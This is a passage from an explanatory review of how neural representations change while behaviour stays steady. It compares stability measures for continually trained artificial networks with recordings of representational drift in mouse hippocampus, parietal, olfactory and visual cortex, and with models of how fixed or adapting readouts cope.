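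Their main theoretical result is an upper bound on D. Let R be the length of the longest old activity vector in the layer. Let ω be the furthest that any input's activity has moved in the layer below, divided by the length of the longest old vector there. Then

D ≤ μ·c·R·(ω² + ω)/(ω² + 1)

where μ and c are constants of the old network, both at least 1. The proof assumes that a linear map can turn each layer's later weights back into its earlier ones. Kim and colleagues checked this by fitting such maps in three kinds of network, and the remaining error fell almost to zero.

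The paper assumes that ω grows in proportion to the number of further tasks. As tasks accumulate, the bound then rises, peaks, and settles towards a plateau of μ·c·R. The paper gives the height of the peak as 1 + √2/4 ≈ 1.35 times the plateau, but its formula gives (1 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.21 times. If each task also changes the weights by a smaller proportion in wider networks, the earliest possible peak comes later in those networks and sooner in deeper layers.

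D cannot exceed R, however much the network changes, because T may be a matrix of zeros, which maps every new feature to zero. The plateau is no lower than this trivial limit, since μ and c are at least 1. The bound therefore improves on the limit only while ω is below 1, that is, before the layer below has moved by the length of its longest vector.

Kim and colleagues tested the predicted pattern on an image network with nine blocks of layers, trained on 50 tasks in sequence. One version used CIFAR-100, with two classes per task, and another used shrunken ImageNet images, with five classes per task. After each task, they refitted a linear probe for the first task and recorded how far its accuracy had dropped. At the last block, the drop grew for about ten tasks and then stayed within a band. On CIFAR-100, the drop levelled off sooner in deeper blocks and later in wider networks. On both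 datasets, the final drop was larger in deeper blocks.

This agrees with the shape of the bound, but the bound can't explain why the loss levelled off, because the network was still well short of the ceiling when forgetting slowed. The discrepancy between the network after its first task and after its last was far smaller than the discrepancy between the first-task network and an untrained one.

Discrepancy and lost probe accuracy were closely related, with a straight line accounting for 88% of the variation on CIFAR-100 and 74% on ImageNet. But the warning from Kornblith and colleagues also applies here. Each block of the standard network produces 8,192 numbers per image, while a two-class CIFAR-100 task has only 1,000 training images. With so many more features than images, a T that makes D exactly zero should generally exist, so any positive D partly reflects how the researchers fitted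 or restricted T.

### Comparing outputs

Outputs are easier to compare than hidden activity because their meaning is fixed. If the third number is the probability of "cat" at one checkpoint, it is at the other too. A measure that compares outputs should account for their order because, as Klabunde and colleagues note, one that ignored it would treat two models as equivalent even if they were certain of different classes.

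The coarsest measure is the difference in accuracy between two checkpoints. Label disagreement, the share of inputs to which they give different labels, also catches changes that cancel out in the accuracy score. If the checkpoints have error rates e and e′, their disagreement must lie between |e − e′| and e + e′. Two checkpoints with 10% error rates can therefore disagree on up to 20% of inputs, while two with 2% error rates can disagree on at most 4%. To account for this, Klabunde and colleagues describe a version that measures where the disagreement falls between its minimum and maximum.

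Over a long training run, comparing only neighbouring checkpoints can miss a lot of change. If each consecutive pair in a series of 20 checkpoints disagrees on 1% of inputs, the share of inputs that change label at some point could be anywhere from 1% to 19%.

KL divergence compares the probabilities themselves. For an old distribution p and a new one q,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p·log(p/q)

where the sum runs over the possible labels or next words. Suppose a model's confidence in one of two answers falls from 90% to 51%. The label stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.35. If its confidence then slips from 51% to 49%, the label flips, but the divergence is only 0.0008. The order of the two distributions matters, since going from 51% back up to 90% gives 0.49. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average. Researchers also use KL divergence to predict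 forgetting.

All these measures need a set of inputs, though not always a large one. Benjamin and colleagues could estimate the distance between two networks' outputs to within a few per cent from a few hundred examples, but that precision applies only to inputs like those they sampled.

### Several verdicts on one pair of checkpoints

| Question | Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| How far have the weights moved? | Euclidean distance | how much each weight matters |
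| How much should that movement affect the output? | Fisher-weighted distance | interactions between weights (diagonal version); effects of large moves |
| Does each input evoke the same activity? | cosine or correlation | changes in overall strength |
| Do the inputs keep their relations to one another? | CKA | rotations and shifts; losses in directions with little variation |
| Would an old readout still work? | frozen probe | changes in the readout's null space |
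| Can a new linear readout still make the distinction? | refitted probe | any change that a linear map can undo |
| Can a linear map recover the old features? | representation discrepancy | whether the task needs the lost features |
| Does the network score as well? | accuracy | gains and losses that cancel out |
| Does it give the same answers? | label agreement | changes in confidence |
| Does it assign the same probabilities? | KL divergence | changes on untested inputs |

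The measures disagreed in an experiment by Si and Qin, who trained an image network on 20 tasks of five ImageNet classes each, using replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into later training. Between the checkpoints after the first and last tasks, accuracy on the first task held up well, but the correlation between the activity vectors for the same images fell substantially. CKA showed an intermediate level of stability. It was roughly 0.68 to 0.80 between those two checkpoints in the last three of the network's four stages, compared with 0.87 to 0.97 between neighbouring checkpoints.

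Si and Qin reasonably conclude that the relational geometry was much more stable than the individual vectors. It is harder to say whether a CKA score of 0.7 indicates stability in absolute terms, because CKA has no natural threshold for stability. Comparing the first checkpoint with an untrained network would help, as Kim and colleagues did for their own measure.

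## Changing neural activity under steady behaviour

Experiments that record from the same neurons days or weeks apart, mostly in mice, have repeatedly found large changes in neural activity with no matching change in behaviour. The size of the change depends heavily on the brain region, and unmeasured differences in behaviour probably account for some of it. Such changes are harder to interpret in a brain than in an artificial network, where a researcher can run identical inputs through two checkpoints. A neuroscientist has to find the same neurons again, put the animal back in what looks like the same situation, and work out whether a changed response reflects a change in the brain or only a difference in what the animal saw or did.

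### What counts as drift

Van der Veldt and colleagues, who reserve the term representational drift for cumulative change without a change in performance, add that the change must not revert to an earlier state. They measure performance on a task, by which they mean a group of inputs about which an animal or network must make decisions, such as odours to tell apart or locations in a room. In the formal version of their definition, the activity at level l of a network is

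h_l = h_{l−1} · w_l + ε

where w_l stands for the incoming connection strengths and ε for noise that averages out over time. Drift is a change in h_l that comes from changes in the weights, with the network's input and output both unchanged.

Drift differs from ordinary fluctuation in that the change does not revert. A neuron's response fluctuates because the cell's excitability and the animal's attention vary, and because synapses release their chemical signals unreliably. Suppose the response takes an independent random step of variance σ² every day. The average squared difference between two days is then σ² times the number of days between them. If the response instead varies independently each day around a fixed value, with variance σ², the average squared difference is 2σ² whether the days are one apart or thirty. Researchers therefore look for similarity that keeps falling as the interval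 grows. This test can still mislead, because a fluctuation that takes a year to revert looks like drift in a month of recordings.

Constant input and output are harder to guarantee. Van der Veldt and colleagues concede that animals rarely receive exactly the same input or behave exactly the same way twice, and recommend recording over long periods and in as many sessions as possible. Extra sessions help if behaviour varies at random, but not if it changes steadily in one direction.

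### Finding the same neurons again

Most of the experiments rely on calcium imaging. In *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, Ziv, Burns and colleagues (2013) used a virus to make neurons produce a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the cell fires a burst of spikes. They implanted a lens above the hippocampus, fixed a base plate to the skull, and attached a microscope weighing less than two grams for each session. Software identified individual cells in the video and matched them across sessions by position. The estimated matching error was under one micrometre, and the centres of the closest cells were at least six micrometres apart. The glow from a single spike is weak, so a cell that seems silent may still be firing a little.

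Spikes can instead be recorded electrically. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) cemented a silicon probe to the skull so that it would not move relative to the brain, and recognised neurons by the shape of their spikes. The median correlation between a neuron's spike shape on the first day and its shape 32 days later was 0.97, compared with 0.31 between different neurons on the same day.

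Mistaking one neuron for another is a serious worry because it would look like drift. Both groups had a check that didn't depend on their matching method. In Ziv and colleagues' mice, cells that responded to a particular place in two sessions generally responded to the same place in both, which would not happen if the software had matched the wrong cells. In Schoonover and colleagues' mice, responses to odours that the animals smelled every day changed less than half as fast as responses to unfamiliar ones, in the same neurons during the same sessions. Confusing the neurons would have affected responses to both sets of odours.

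Experimenters also try to let animals finish learning before taking measurements. The mice in *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory* practised on two tracks for 8 to 11 days, until they ran at least 60 laps on each for two days in a row. The researchers then imaged them every other day for two weeks.

### Places, turns and odours

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for forming memories of events, that fire when an animal is in a particular area, called the cell's place field. Ziv and colleagues followed 515 to 1,040 cells in each of four mice as the animals ran back and forth along a familiar 84-centimetre track, in ten sessions over 45 days. About 31% of the cells were active in any one session, but only 2.8% were active in all ten. Of the cells with a place field in one session, about 25% had one again five days later and about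 15% had one 30 days later. The fields that returned had shifted by a median of only 3.5 centimetres.

Most of this turnover had already happened after five days. Only the further fall from 25% to 15% is direct evidence that change accumulated over the following weeks, so some of the turnover may come from a stable pool of cells that are active at some times and not others.

Ziv and colleagues also fitted a decoder to one day's activity to estimate the mouse's position, then applied it unchanged to other days. Its median error was nearly always below 7 centimetres on the day it was fitted, and about 7 to 13 centimetres up to 30 days later, still far better than chance. But they gave the decoder only the cells that had place fields on both days. This made the test easier than the task other brain areas face, because those areas also receive signals from cells that have lost their place fields.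 In *Drift and stability in memory-related activity of hippocampal neurons*, classifiers decoded position accurately within a session but failed on other days.

Whether a decoder keeps working also depends on what it has to recover. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* describes mice that explored enclosures of varying shape over 32 days. Their neural activity changed over time, but mostly at right angles to the differences between contexts, so a decoder of context fitted at one time still worked weeks later.

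None of this establishes that behaviour can depend on changing activity, since a mouse may not need its hippocampus to run up and down a track. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, make this complaint about earlier work and chose a task that does need the area they recorded. Their mice ran through a virtual maze shaped like a T, in which white or black walls at the start indicated whether to turn left or right at the end. The researchers recorded from the posterior parietal cortex, which helps to link what an animal perceives to what it does. When they suppressed activity there in a separate group of mice, accuracy fell from about 85% to just above chance, even weeks after the animals had mastered the task. (The suppression may have spread somewhat beyond the target area.)

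The recordings covered five mice over about a month. On any one day, about 29% of the active neurons distinguished the two kinds of trial, but only about 2% of these did so on every day they were identified. The researchers modelled each neuron's activity using the mouse's position, its running and other features of the trial. After about 20 days, a neuron whose activity had fitted such a model was more likely to have lost or switched its relationship to these features than to have kept it. The mice performed almost perfectly from the first few trials of each day, so they weren't forgetting the task overnight and relearning it.

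A decoder fitted on one day became less accurate as the time between fitting and testing increased, but it still distinguished the kinds of trial better than chance, and using more neurons improved it. It still worked because most neurons gained or lost a preference for one kind of trial, while fewer than 5% reversed their preference.

It seems unlikely that the mice relied on the few stable neurons and ignored the rest. The most stable neurons carried little information about the kind of trial until the mouse was about to turn, whereas suppressing the area impaired performance only during the first half of the trial. For most of the maze, the least stable neurons were more informative than the most stable ones, even when read by a decoder fitted several days earlier. Of the mouse experiments, this one gives the best evidence that an animal can behave steadily while using activity that changes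 from week to week.

Driscoll and colleagues then taught two of the mice two more wall patterns each. Learning these slightly increased how fast neural activity changed within a session, but the rate of change across days stayed about the same. The mice still responded correctly to the original patterns, but they had kept practising them, so the experiment doesn't show how well a mouse would remember old patterns if it learned new ones without practising the old ones.

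Schoonover and colleagues found even more change in the piriform cortex, the primary cortical area for smell. They followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days and presented four or eight neutral odours every eight days. Within a day, a neuron's responses to an odour in some trials explained 94% of the variation in its responses in other trials. This fell to 52% over eight days and 8% over 32 days. A linear classifier fitted on the first day performed close to chance by the end. When it used only the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff, its accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.33, where chance was 0.25.

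Relational geometry also changed. The table of correlations between responses to different odours became less like the original over time, approaching what would be expected if the odour labels were shuffled. By contrast, in the image network that Si and Qin trained, the geometry was much more stable than the activity of individual units. The comparison is slightly biased against finding stable geometry in the mice, because Schoonover and colleagues deliberately chose dissimilar odours, and earlier work had found consistent geometry across animals only for highly similar ones.

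These mice had no task other than smelling odours. To add a measure of behaviour, the researchers paired one odour with a foot shock in five mice and left another unpaired. The mice continued to retreat selectively from the shock odour throughout the experiment, but their neural response to it drifted about as fast as their responses to neutral odours. The rate was roughly one degree a day, measured as the angle between the recorded population's activity at different times, where 90 degrees means no resemblance. This stable behaviour may not have depended on the activity that changed. Schoonover and colleagues themselves question whether the piriform cortex establishes an odour's identity.

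Daily exposure slowed the drift to about 0.4 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odours, but the difference disappeared once daily exposure stopped. In the hippocampus, practice seems to speed up drift. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite experiments in which mice that regularly revisited an environment showed faster drift.

### Codes that stay put

Several findings show stability instead of drift. Van der Veldt and colleagues note that bats flying fixed routes keep exceptionally stable spatial tuning, and that face-selective neurons in non-human primates can preserve their preferences for months. The bats are especially strong evidence against the view that spatial codes must drift. According to *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, behavioural variability could fully account for apparent drift in hippocampal recordings from freely flying bats. The difference from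 mice could be due to the species or to how repetitive the behaviour is, and matched experiments would be needed to tell which.

The evidence from songbirds is divided. An adult zebra finch sings one well-learned song with little variation, driven by precisely timed firing in a premotor area called HVC. One study that van der Veldt and colleagues cite found drift there, especially when birds were practising or had just slept. Another found very little when birds were performing their stereotyped song. Driscoll and colleagues cite a third that found both stable and changing features. Some of this disagreement may be due to when the researchers recorded, because a practising bird may still be adjusting its song.

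Most studies of the mammalian motor cortex have found stable activity, but some have found small shifts over days. Driscoll and colleagues call the question controversial. Any shifts are smaller than those in the hippocampus or the parietal cortex.

According to *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations*, early electrode recordings from small numbers of cells in rats found hippocampal place fields that were stable for weeks, whereas later recordings in mice found less stability. The mice's place fields were considerably more consistent when the animals had to attend to their location. Ziv and colleagues attribute the earlier emphasis on stability partly to sample size, since researchers had usually followed tens of cells or fewer. A small sample of reliable cells can also make the code look stable if the experimenter loses track of the others.

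A separate line of research looks for the cells that store a particular memory, often called its engram. Researchers label neurons that were strongly active while an animal learned something, then test whether the same neurons are active when it remembers. Zaki and Cai (2024), in *Memory engram stability and flexibility*, review many experiments in which large numbers of the labelled neurons were active again. This need not contradict Ziv and colleagues, who also found that some of the same cells returned with the same place fields. The evidence conflicts on whether the labelled cells are unusually stable. One study in Zaki and Cai's review found that cells expressing the marker gene cFos had less stable place fields than other cells, while another found that their fields were highly stable.

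### Where drift is greatest

Van der Veldt and colleagues use these results to compare drift across brain areas. Drift is slowest in areas close to sensory input or motor output, faster in association areas such as the parietal cortex, and fastest in the hippocampus. They propose that drift accumulates from one area to the next, because each area is affected by changes in its inputs and adds further changes through its own plasticity. Drift should therefore be greatest in the areas furthest from both the senses and the muscles.

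Findings on smell fit part of this picture well. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports relatively stable responses over six months in the bulb, which relays smell signals to the cortex. Results for vision are mixed, even within one area. In *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, Bauer, Lewin and colleagues (2024) measured each neuron's preferred orientation, the angle of an edge or stripe to which it responds most. The preferred orientation shifted by a median of only about 0.3 degrees a day. Other studies have found more drift in the same area when mice watch films.

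The 0.3 degrees is not comparable to the one degree a day in piriform cortex, because the first is an angle in the visual scene and the second is how far the activity of a population of neurons has turned from its earlier direction. Most comparisons between brain areas have a similar problem, because laboratories use different species, tasks and measures.

Some findings are hard to reconcile with the additive account. The piriform cortex receives input directly from the stable olfactory bulb, yet its responses had almost entirely changed after a month. Schoonover and colleagues suggest that its unstructured wiring may be the reason, which would mean that the type of circuit matters more than its distance from the nose. Within the hippocampus, *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations* reports prominent drift in CA2, largely stable spatial preferences in CA3, and intermediate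 drift in CA1, where Ziv and colleagues recorded. Neurons in the lateral septum, which receives input from the hippocampus, are comparatively stable. Van der Veldt and colleagues partly allow for this by describing the map as a broad summary and saying that drift does not follow a strict hierarchy. It is probably safest to treat the map as a rough generalisation about where drift is large, which leaves the cause open.

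Most of the evidence comes from mice, though studies have also reported drift in monkeys, songbirds, zebrafish and humans. The human evidence is sparse. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite two studies, and a 2023 paper by Roth and Merriam reports drift in human primary visual cortex.

### Was the situation really the same?

A mouse that performs a task perfectly can still vary in how fast it runs, how alert it is or where it looks. Suppose a neuron in the visual cortex fires five spikes in response to a film clip, plus three more whenever the mouse is running. If the mouse stands still on Monday and runs on Friday, the neuron's response rises from five spikes to eight, although its sensitivity to the clip and to running has not changed. A researcher who tracked only the clip would record this as drift.

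Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, looked for this effect in public recordings that other researchers had used to document drift. Mice watched the same 30-second film many times, in two blocks more than an hour apart. Activity in the primary visual cortex changed more between showings when pupil size, a sign of arousal, also changed more. In mice that behaved similarly in both blocks, activity stayed fairly similar too, so time alone contributed little. The relationship was weaker in a second dataset, where longer blocks gave behaviour more time to change within each one.

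Sadeh and Clopath also tested whether arousal simply amplifies a neuron's response to the film. If it did, the neurons that responded most reliably to the film should have been most affected by arousal. They found no such relationship, which suggests that the effect of behaviour is added to the response, as in the example of the running mouse. Their results are a strong reason to distrust measurements of drift in visual cortex that ignore behaviour. But the recordings lasted only hours, so they provide less evidence about changes over weeks.

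Schoonover and colleagues had argued that changes in arousal could not explain their results because the changes in neural response accumulated, whereas arousal should go up and down. In *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) found that changes in where people look can accumulate too, which makes them harder to rule out than arousal. Fourteen adults looked freely at photographs in six sessions over about three weeks, with some photographs appearing in every session. Their gaze became more concentrated as the images grew familiar, and their gaze patterns differed more between sessions that were further apart.

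The researchers then dimmed the parts of each photograph that a participant had looked at less, and fed the result to CORnet-S, an artificial network designed to resemble the primate visual system. At all four of the network's stages, activity differed more between two viewings of a photograph when more sessions separated them. Because the network's weights never changed, this apparent drift came entirely from the input.

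The effect was real but very small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between gaze patterns was on average about 0.03 greater for sessions five apart than for sessions one apart, and the number of sessions between them accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation. The trends in the network's activity were of a similar size. Yuan and colleagues conclude that shifts in gaze are sufficient to cause drift in the visual cortex. Their experiment supports the direction of this change, but they recorded no neurons, and their figures give no reason to think that gaze could reduce a classifier to chance within a month. They accept that intrinsic drift also exists. Their account helps explain why drift appears more often with films and natural photographs than with simple striped patterns, which offer little to explore.

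Bauer and colleagues showed mice striped patterns and measured neurons' preferred orientation, partly because running and arousal hardly affect it. They imaged the mice on 12 to 15 days over a month. Preferred orientations correlated at 0.97 from one day to the next and at 0.80 across 20 days. They differed too little between running and stationary trials within a session to explain the change over weeks. When the researchers removed the half of the changes that behaviour was most likely to have influenced, the overall drift stayed much the same. So behaviour does not explain some of the drift in visual cortex, although this drift is slow.

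The models that Driscoll and colleagues fitted to parietal neurons address the same worry, because they include the mouse's running and what it saw. If neurons had kept a fixed relationship to these variables, a model fitted on one day should have worked on later days even if the mouse behaved differently, but it didn't. The researchers also compared the trials in which behaviour was most and least alike, and found that the difference in population activity was small compared with the change over time. However, a model can't correct for behaviour that nobody recorded, such as small whisker movements.

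Climer, Davoudi and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments*, took the more direct approach of making the environment as repeatable as they could. Their mice ran on a treadmill through a virtual maze, and a cone over the nose supplied identical smells each time (Touchstone, 2025). The representations still drifted, and the remaining differences in environment and behaviour did not detectably affect the rate. According to IFLScience's *Memories of places drift in the brain*, which quotes the paper, 164 of the 391 place cells identified in six mice on the first day (41.9%) had the same place fields on the fifth. Five days is too short to show much about how far the change would eventually go, and repeating the same display does not control where an animal looks. Even so, subtle variations in behaviour would need surprisingly large effects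 to displace or remove more than half of the place fields.

Another way to test the objection that drift is only a by-product of behaviour is to change the brain and see whether the drift changes. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025) inhibited neurons in the dentate gyrus, upstream of CA1, while mice repeatedly visited familiar virtual environments. Drift in CA1 fell markedly, which is hard to reconcile with the objection unless the inhibited neurons are the ones that pass on the behavioural differences. The changes were also concentrated around the transitions between episodes rather than building up continuously during an experience, which complicates the usual description of drift as gradual.

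Given these replies, behaviour remains a substantial part of the explanation for the change in visual cortex, particularly for films and over short periods. It is much less likely to explain most of the change in the hippocampus or the parietal cortex. In the piriform cortex, general arousal does not easily explain why drift rates differ for familiar and unfamiliar odours, since the neurons responded to both in the same sessions, though a mouse might sniff them differently.

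### What the synapses do

The brain's closest equivalent to a weight is the strength of a synapse, the junction through which one neuron affects another. Researchers often track synapses by imaging dendritic spines, tiny protrusions where a neuron receives input, and treat the size of a spine as a proxy for the strength of its synapse.

Spines appear and disappear continually in adult animals. Driscoll and colleagues cite experiments in which only a small fraction of synaptic connections lasted for weeks in some cases. They also cite a finding that spines turn over faster in the hippocampus than in the primary cortical area for touch, which matches the regional pattern of drift. Learning can't be the only cause of this turnover, because synapses also change without neural activity, as Bauer and colleagues note. The brain therefore has rather little parametric stability, as the term is defined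 for artificial networks.

It would be natural to conclude that synapse turnover produces drift, but the two do not always go together. The olfactory bulb undergoes extensive structural change and continues to gain new neurons in adulthood, yet its responses to odours are relatively stable for six months. Spines also turn over in the mouse visual cortex, where preferred orientations move slowly. Drift could even occur without any change in the synapses. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* demonstrates this in a model where only the excitability of the neurons varies. (Excitability would count as a parameter too in an artificial network, where it corresponds roughly to a unit's bias.)

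Testing whether synaptic turnover and drift are linked would require following synapses, activity and behaviour in the same animals over the same weeks, and there is very little evidence of this kind. Ziv, Driscoll, Schoonover and their colleagues tracked activity but not the synapses behind it. Bauer and colleagues relied on a computer model of the synapses to study how much random synaptic change and experience each contributed to the drift they saw. The case for a link therefore rests mainly on comparing averages from different animals, often in different laboratories.

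## How behaviour survives a changing neural code

Because so few recordings follow synapses, activity and behaviour in the same animals, most explanations of drift come from models. A model has to explain why activity keeps changing after an animal has learned a task, and why this change affects behaviour so little. Some possible causes of drift don't affect the readout, but others would ruin it unless something repaired the damage.

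### What could drive drift

Random changes in synapses are one likely source of drift, and learning partly corrects them. Most models of this correction use Hebbian plasticity, in which a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Bauer and colleagues fitted mice with goggles that let them see only a narrow range of orientations. What the mice saw biased the direction in which neurons' preferred orientations drifted, but not how far. In their model, unstable synapses cause most of the drift, and Hebbian plasticity normally limits it. Eppler, Lai and colleagues (2025) give a similar account of drift in the mouse auditory cortex in *Representational drift reflects ongoing balancing of stochastic changes by Hebbian learning*.

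Learning could also cause drift. A network that keeps training after it has mastered a task can move among equally good solutions, because each new example shifts the weights a little. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, attribute drift to the tendency of noisy training to favour some of these solutions. Storing new memories may have a similar effect, since it changes synapses that older memories use. Natrajan and Fitzgerald (2025) argue in *Stability through plasticity* that repairing an old memory will probably produce a new pattern of activity instead of restoring the original one.

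Even input that has nothing to do with the task can cause drift. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, demonstrates this in several networks. The simplest uses Oja's rule, a Hebbian rule for a layer with output y = Wx:

ΔW = η·y·(x − Wᵀy)ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate and Wᵀy is a reconstruction of the input from the output, so the weights change according to what the reconstruction misses. After training, the output keeps the directions in which the input varies most, x∥, and filters out the rest, x⊥. For an input containing both, the output is Wx∥ and the reconstruction misses exactly x⊥, which gives

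ΔW = η·(Wx∥)·x⊥ᵀ

The disturbance to the weights is zero if either the relevant or the irrelevant part of the input is absent. An irrelevant smell, for example, would disturb the weights only when it accompanied something relevant, although it never affected the output. Further learning removes the error but doesn't return the weights exactly to their earlier values, so the representation of the relevant input rotates over many examples.

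If the relevant directions have variance 1 and the irrelevant ones a small variance λ, the drift rate with n inputs and m outputs is about η³λ²(m − 1)(n − m)/8. Doubling the irrelevant variance therefore quadruples the drift. When m equals n, there are no irrelevant directions to filter out and this kind of drift stops, whereas drift from random synaptic noise keeps growing with m. Pashakhanloo found no study that specifically examined how irrelevant stimuli affect drift, and suggests testing the idea with odour tasks in which the experimenter controls the distracting smells. The formulas cover only linear networks, but a simulated nonlinear network also drifted faster when its irrelevant input varied more.

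Drift can also come from changes in neurons' excitability while the synaptic weights stay fixed. In *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, Haimerl and Machens (2025) simulate neurons that inhibit one another. When one neuron becomes less excitable, it inhibits its neighbours less, so they respond more strongly to the stimuli it used to cover, and their preferred stimuli shift towards its own. The network still represents its input almost as accurately, and the same readout still works.

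The model predicts that a neuron's preferred stimulus can shift only so far, because its fixed connections anchor its tuning. Noisy synapses would eventually let the preference drift to any stimulus, so this prediction could distinguish the two explanations. Fluctuating excitability can also change synapses, however. In the model from *Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability* (2024), highly excitable neurons become active together with the neurons that already store a memory, which remodels the connections among them. An output neuron can still read the memory, but only if its own synapses are plastic.

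### One direction in a hundred

A downstream neuron that sums its inputs with fixed weights has one readout direction, and every direction at right angles to it is in the null space.

Suppose the activity has 100 dimensions, the readout direction has unit length, and the signal along it has size 1. Each day the activity takes an independent step of size 0.3 in a random direction. Because the steps partly cancel, the activity is about 0.3√t from its starting point after t days. On average, the square of this distance is divided equally among the 100 dimensions, so the typical error along the readout direction is one tenth of the distance, or 0.03√t.

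After 100 days, the code has moved by about 3, three times the size of the signal, but the readout has moved by only 0.3. The patterns of activity would look almost completely different, but an animal relying on the readout might perform as well as before. After 1,000 days, however, the readout error is about 0.95, nearly as large as the signal.

Redundancy, in which many neurons carry overlapping information, gives a code more dimensions than a task needs. With 1,000 dimensions and the same total step, the error would take 10,000 days to reach 0.95. The extra dimensions delay failure but do not prevent it, because part of every random step still falls along the readout direction. A fixed readout lasts indefinitely only if drift avoids that direction entirely or something corrects the error. The correction can be weak; removing a tenth of the accumulated error each day would make the typical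 error level off at about 0.07.

### Testing a fixed readout on parietal recordings

Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, looked for this protection in Driscoll and colleagues' recordings of mice running through a virtual maze. They fitted linear decoders, which take a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, to estimate each mouse's position, speed and heading. Decoders fitted and tested on the same day had an average position error of 47 centimetres in a 4.5-metre maze, compared with about 1.5 metres expected by chance. About ten well-chosen neurons were enough to decode the task well on any one day, but the best neurons on one day were rarely the best on another.

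Decoders fitted on one day again did worse on other days, so the researchers fitted a single decoder to all of each mouse's sessions. Each mouse had seven to ten sessions over 7 to 15 days, with 101 to 146 neurons. The single decoder worked in all four mice, with somewhat more error than decoders fitted afresh each day. It also did much better than it did in simulations where the code drifted at random and single-day decoders got worse at the same rate as in the real data. Restricting the simulated drift to 14 to 26 dimensions, about a fifth of the total, reproduced the real result in three of the mice.

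So a fixed readout could have been unaffected by much of the drift over a week or two. But the researchers found that readout by fitting it to every session at once. On the first day, a mouse's brain has no data from the second week, and these results don't show how it could choose the right weights in advance.

Some of the drift also fell outside the null space. Rule and colleagues measured how closely the drift aligned with the directions that encode the mouse's location, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect alignment. The average was 0.15, and random drift would rarely have exceeded about 0.07. Alignment with the directions in which activity varied from trial to trial was higher, at 0.36. Drift mostly followed variation that a good readout already has to tolerate, but enough of it affected the encoding of location to eventually degrade any fixed readout.

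To calculate how much the readout would need to change, they next fitted a separate decoder for each day while penalising differences in weights between consecutive days. Changes of roughly 12 to 25% per session were enough to match decoders fitted without that penalty. This calculation also used hindsight, so they tried a rule that a synapse could plausibly follow, in which each weight changes according to its own input and the latest decoding error. The rule changed the weights by about 10% a day and did about as well as the fixed decoder fitted to all the sessions. On the simulated random drift, it needed changes of 93% a day to do equally well.

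The 10% figure is probably too high for a real neuron, which receives many more inputs than the recordings contained. When the researchers pooled 1,238 cells from different mice, the necessary change fell below 4% a day. However, the rule requires the mouse's true position to calculate the error. An animal practising a task may get this information from its senses and from rewards, but its source between practice sessions is less clear.

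Haimerl and Machens offer a reason to doubt that the readout has to change. In their simulation the true readout never changes, yet a decoder fitted to one day's activity fails on later days. The decoder relies on the neurons' tuning on the day it was fitted, which depends partly on how excitable their neighbours are that day. Fitting a decoder to many days recovers much of the lost accuracy. Rule and colleagues saw the same pattern, and their multi-day decoder might have fallen short only because they recorded a small part of the population. Their result is therefore strong evidence against a perfect fixed linear readout of the recorded neurons, but weaker evidence against one for the whole area. Godin and Thivierge (2026), in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, note that experiments and models increasingly show drift in both null and coding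 dimensions.

### The direction of drift in visual cortex

In *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, Aitken, Garrett and colleagues (2022) studied the direction in which activity in the mouse primary visual cortex changes between sessions. In one public dataset, 73 mice watched a 30-second film ten times in each of three sessions. For each second of film, the researchers calculated the vector from the average response in one session to the average response in a later one. This vector was typically slightly longer than the response vector itself.

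About half of the arrow's length, far more than expected by chance, lay within the few directions in which responses to the same second of film already varied most between showings. The most active neurons also tended to become less active, while activity grew in directions that had varied little before. A second dataset, in which mice licked when an image changed, gave similar results. Drift in visual cortex therefore follows directions of existing variability, as it does in parietal cortex.

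Classifiers that distinguished the start of the film from its end pointed in different directions in different sessions, 57 degrees apart on average, yet a classifier from one session worked nearly as well on another. Rotating the classifiers by the same angle in random directions gave only slightly lower accuracy. Most of the protection therefore came from the neural code having many dimensions, rather than from drift being confined to directions the classifier doesn't use.

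Responses to different stimuli also tended to move together. In the licking task, the directions of movement for detected and missed changes were 57 to 69 degrees apart on average, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart. Shared movement disrupts the readout less because it shifts both responses the same way along it, which partly preserves the difference between them.

These results are weaker evidence of slow drift than the size of the arrows suggests. Sessions nine days apart differed only slightly more than sessions one day apart, so much of the change may be variation between sessions that doesn't accumulate. Aitken and colleagues point out that some change could still be accumulating more slowly.

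The researchers also trained image classifiers until their accuracy was steady, then kept training them with various kinds of added noise. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, best reproduced the geometry of the mouse data. Because an artificial network's readout is known, the researchers could compare the drift with it directly. The drift was almost perpendicular to the readout, which turned by only 2.6 degrees over five passes through the training data. Two random directions in a space with that many dimensions would also be almost perpendicular, so this result is not evidence that anything kept the drift away from the readout.

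### Readouts that keep up

If drift does affect the readout's output, the readout has to change to keep behaviour stable. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (2024) compares two simulated networks whose hidden weights drift. In one, continued learning keeps realigning the readout with the hidden activity, and the error on new data stays low. In the other, the readout is frozen, the hidden weights drift without a learning signal, and performance deteriorates badly.

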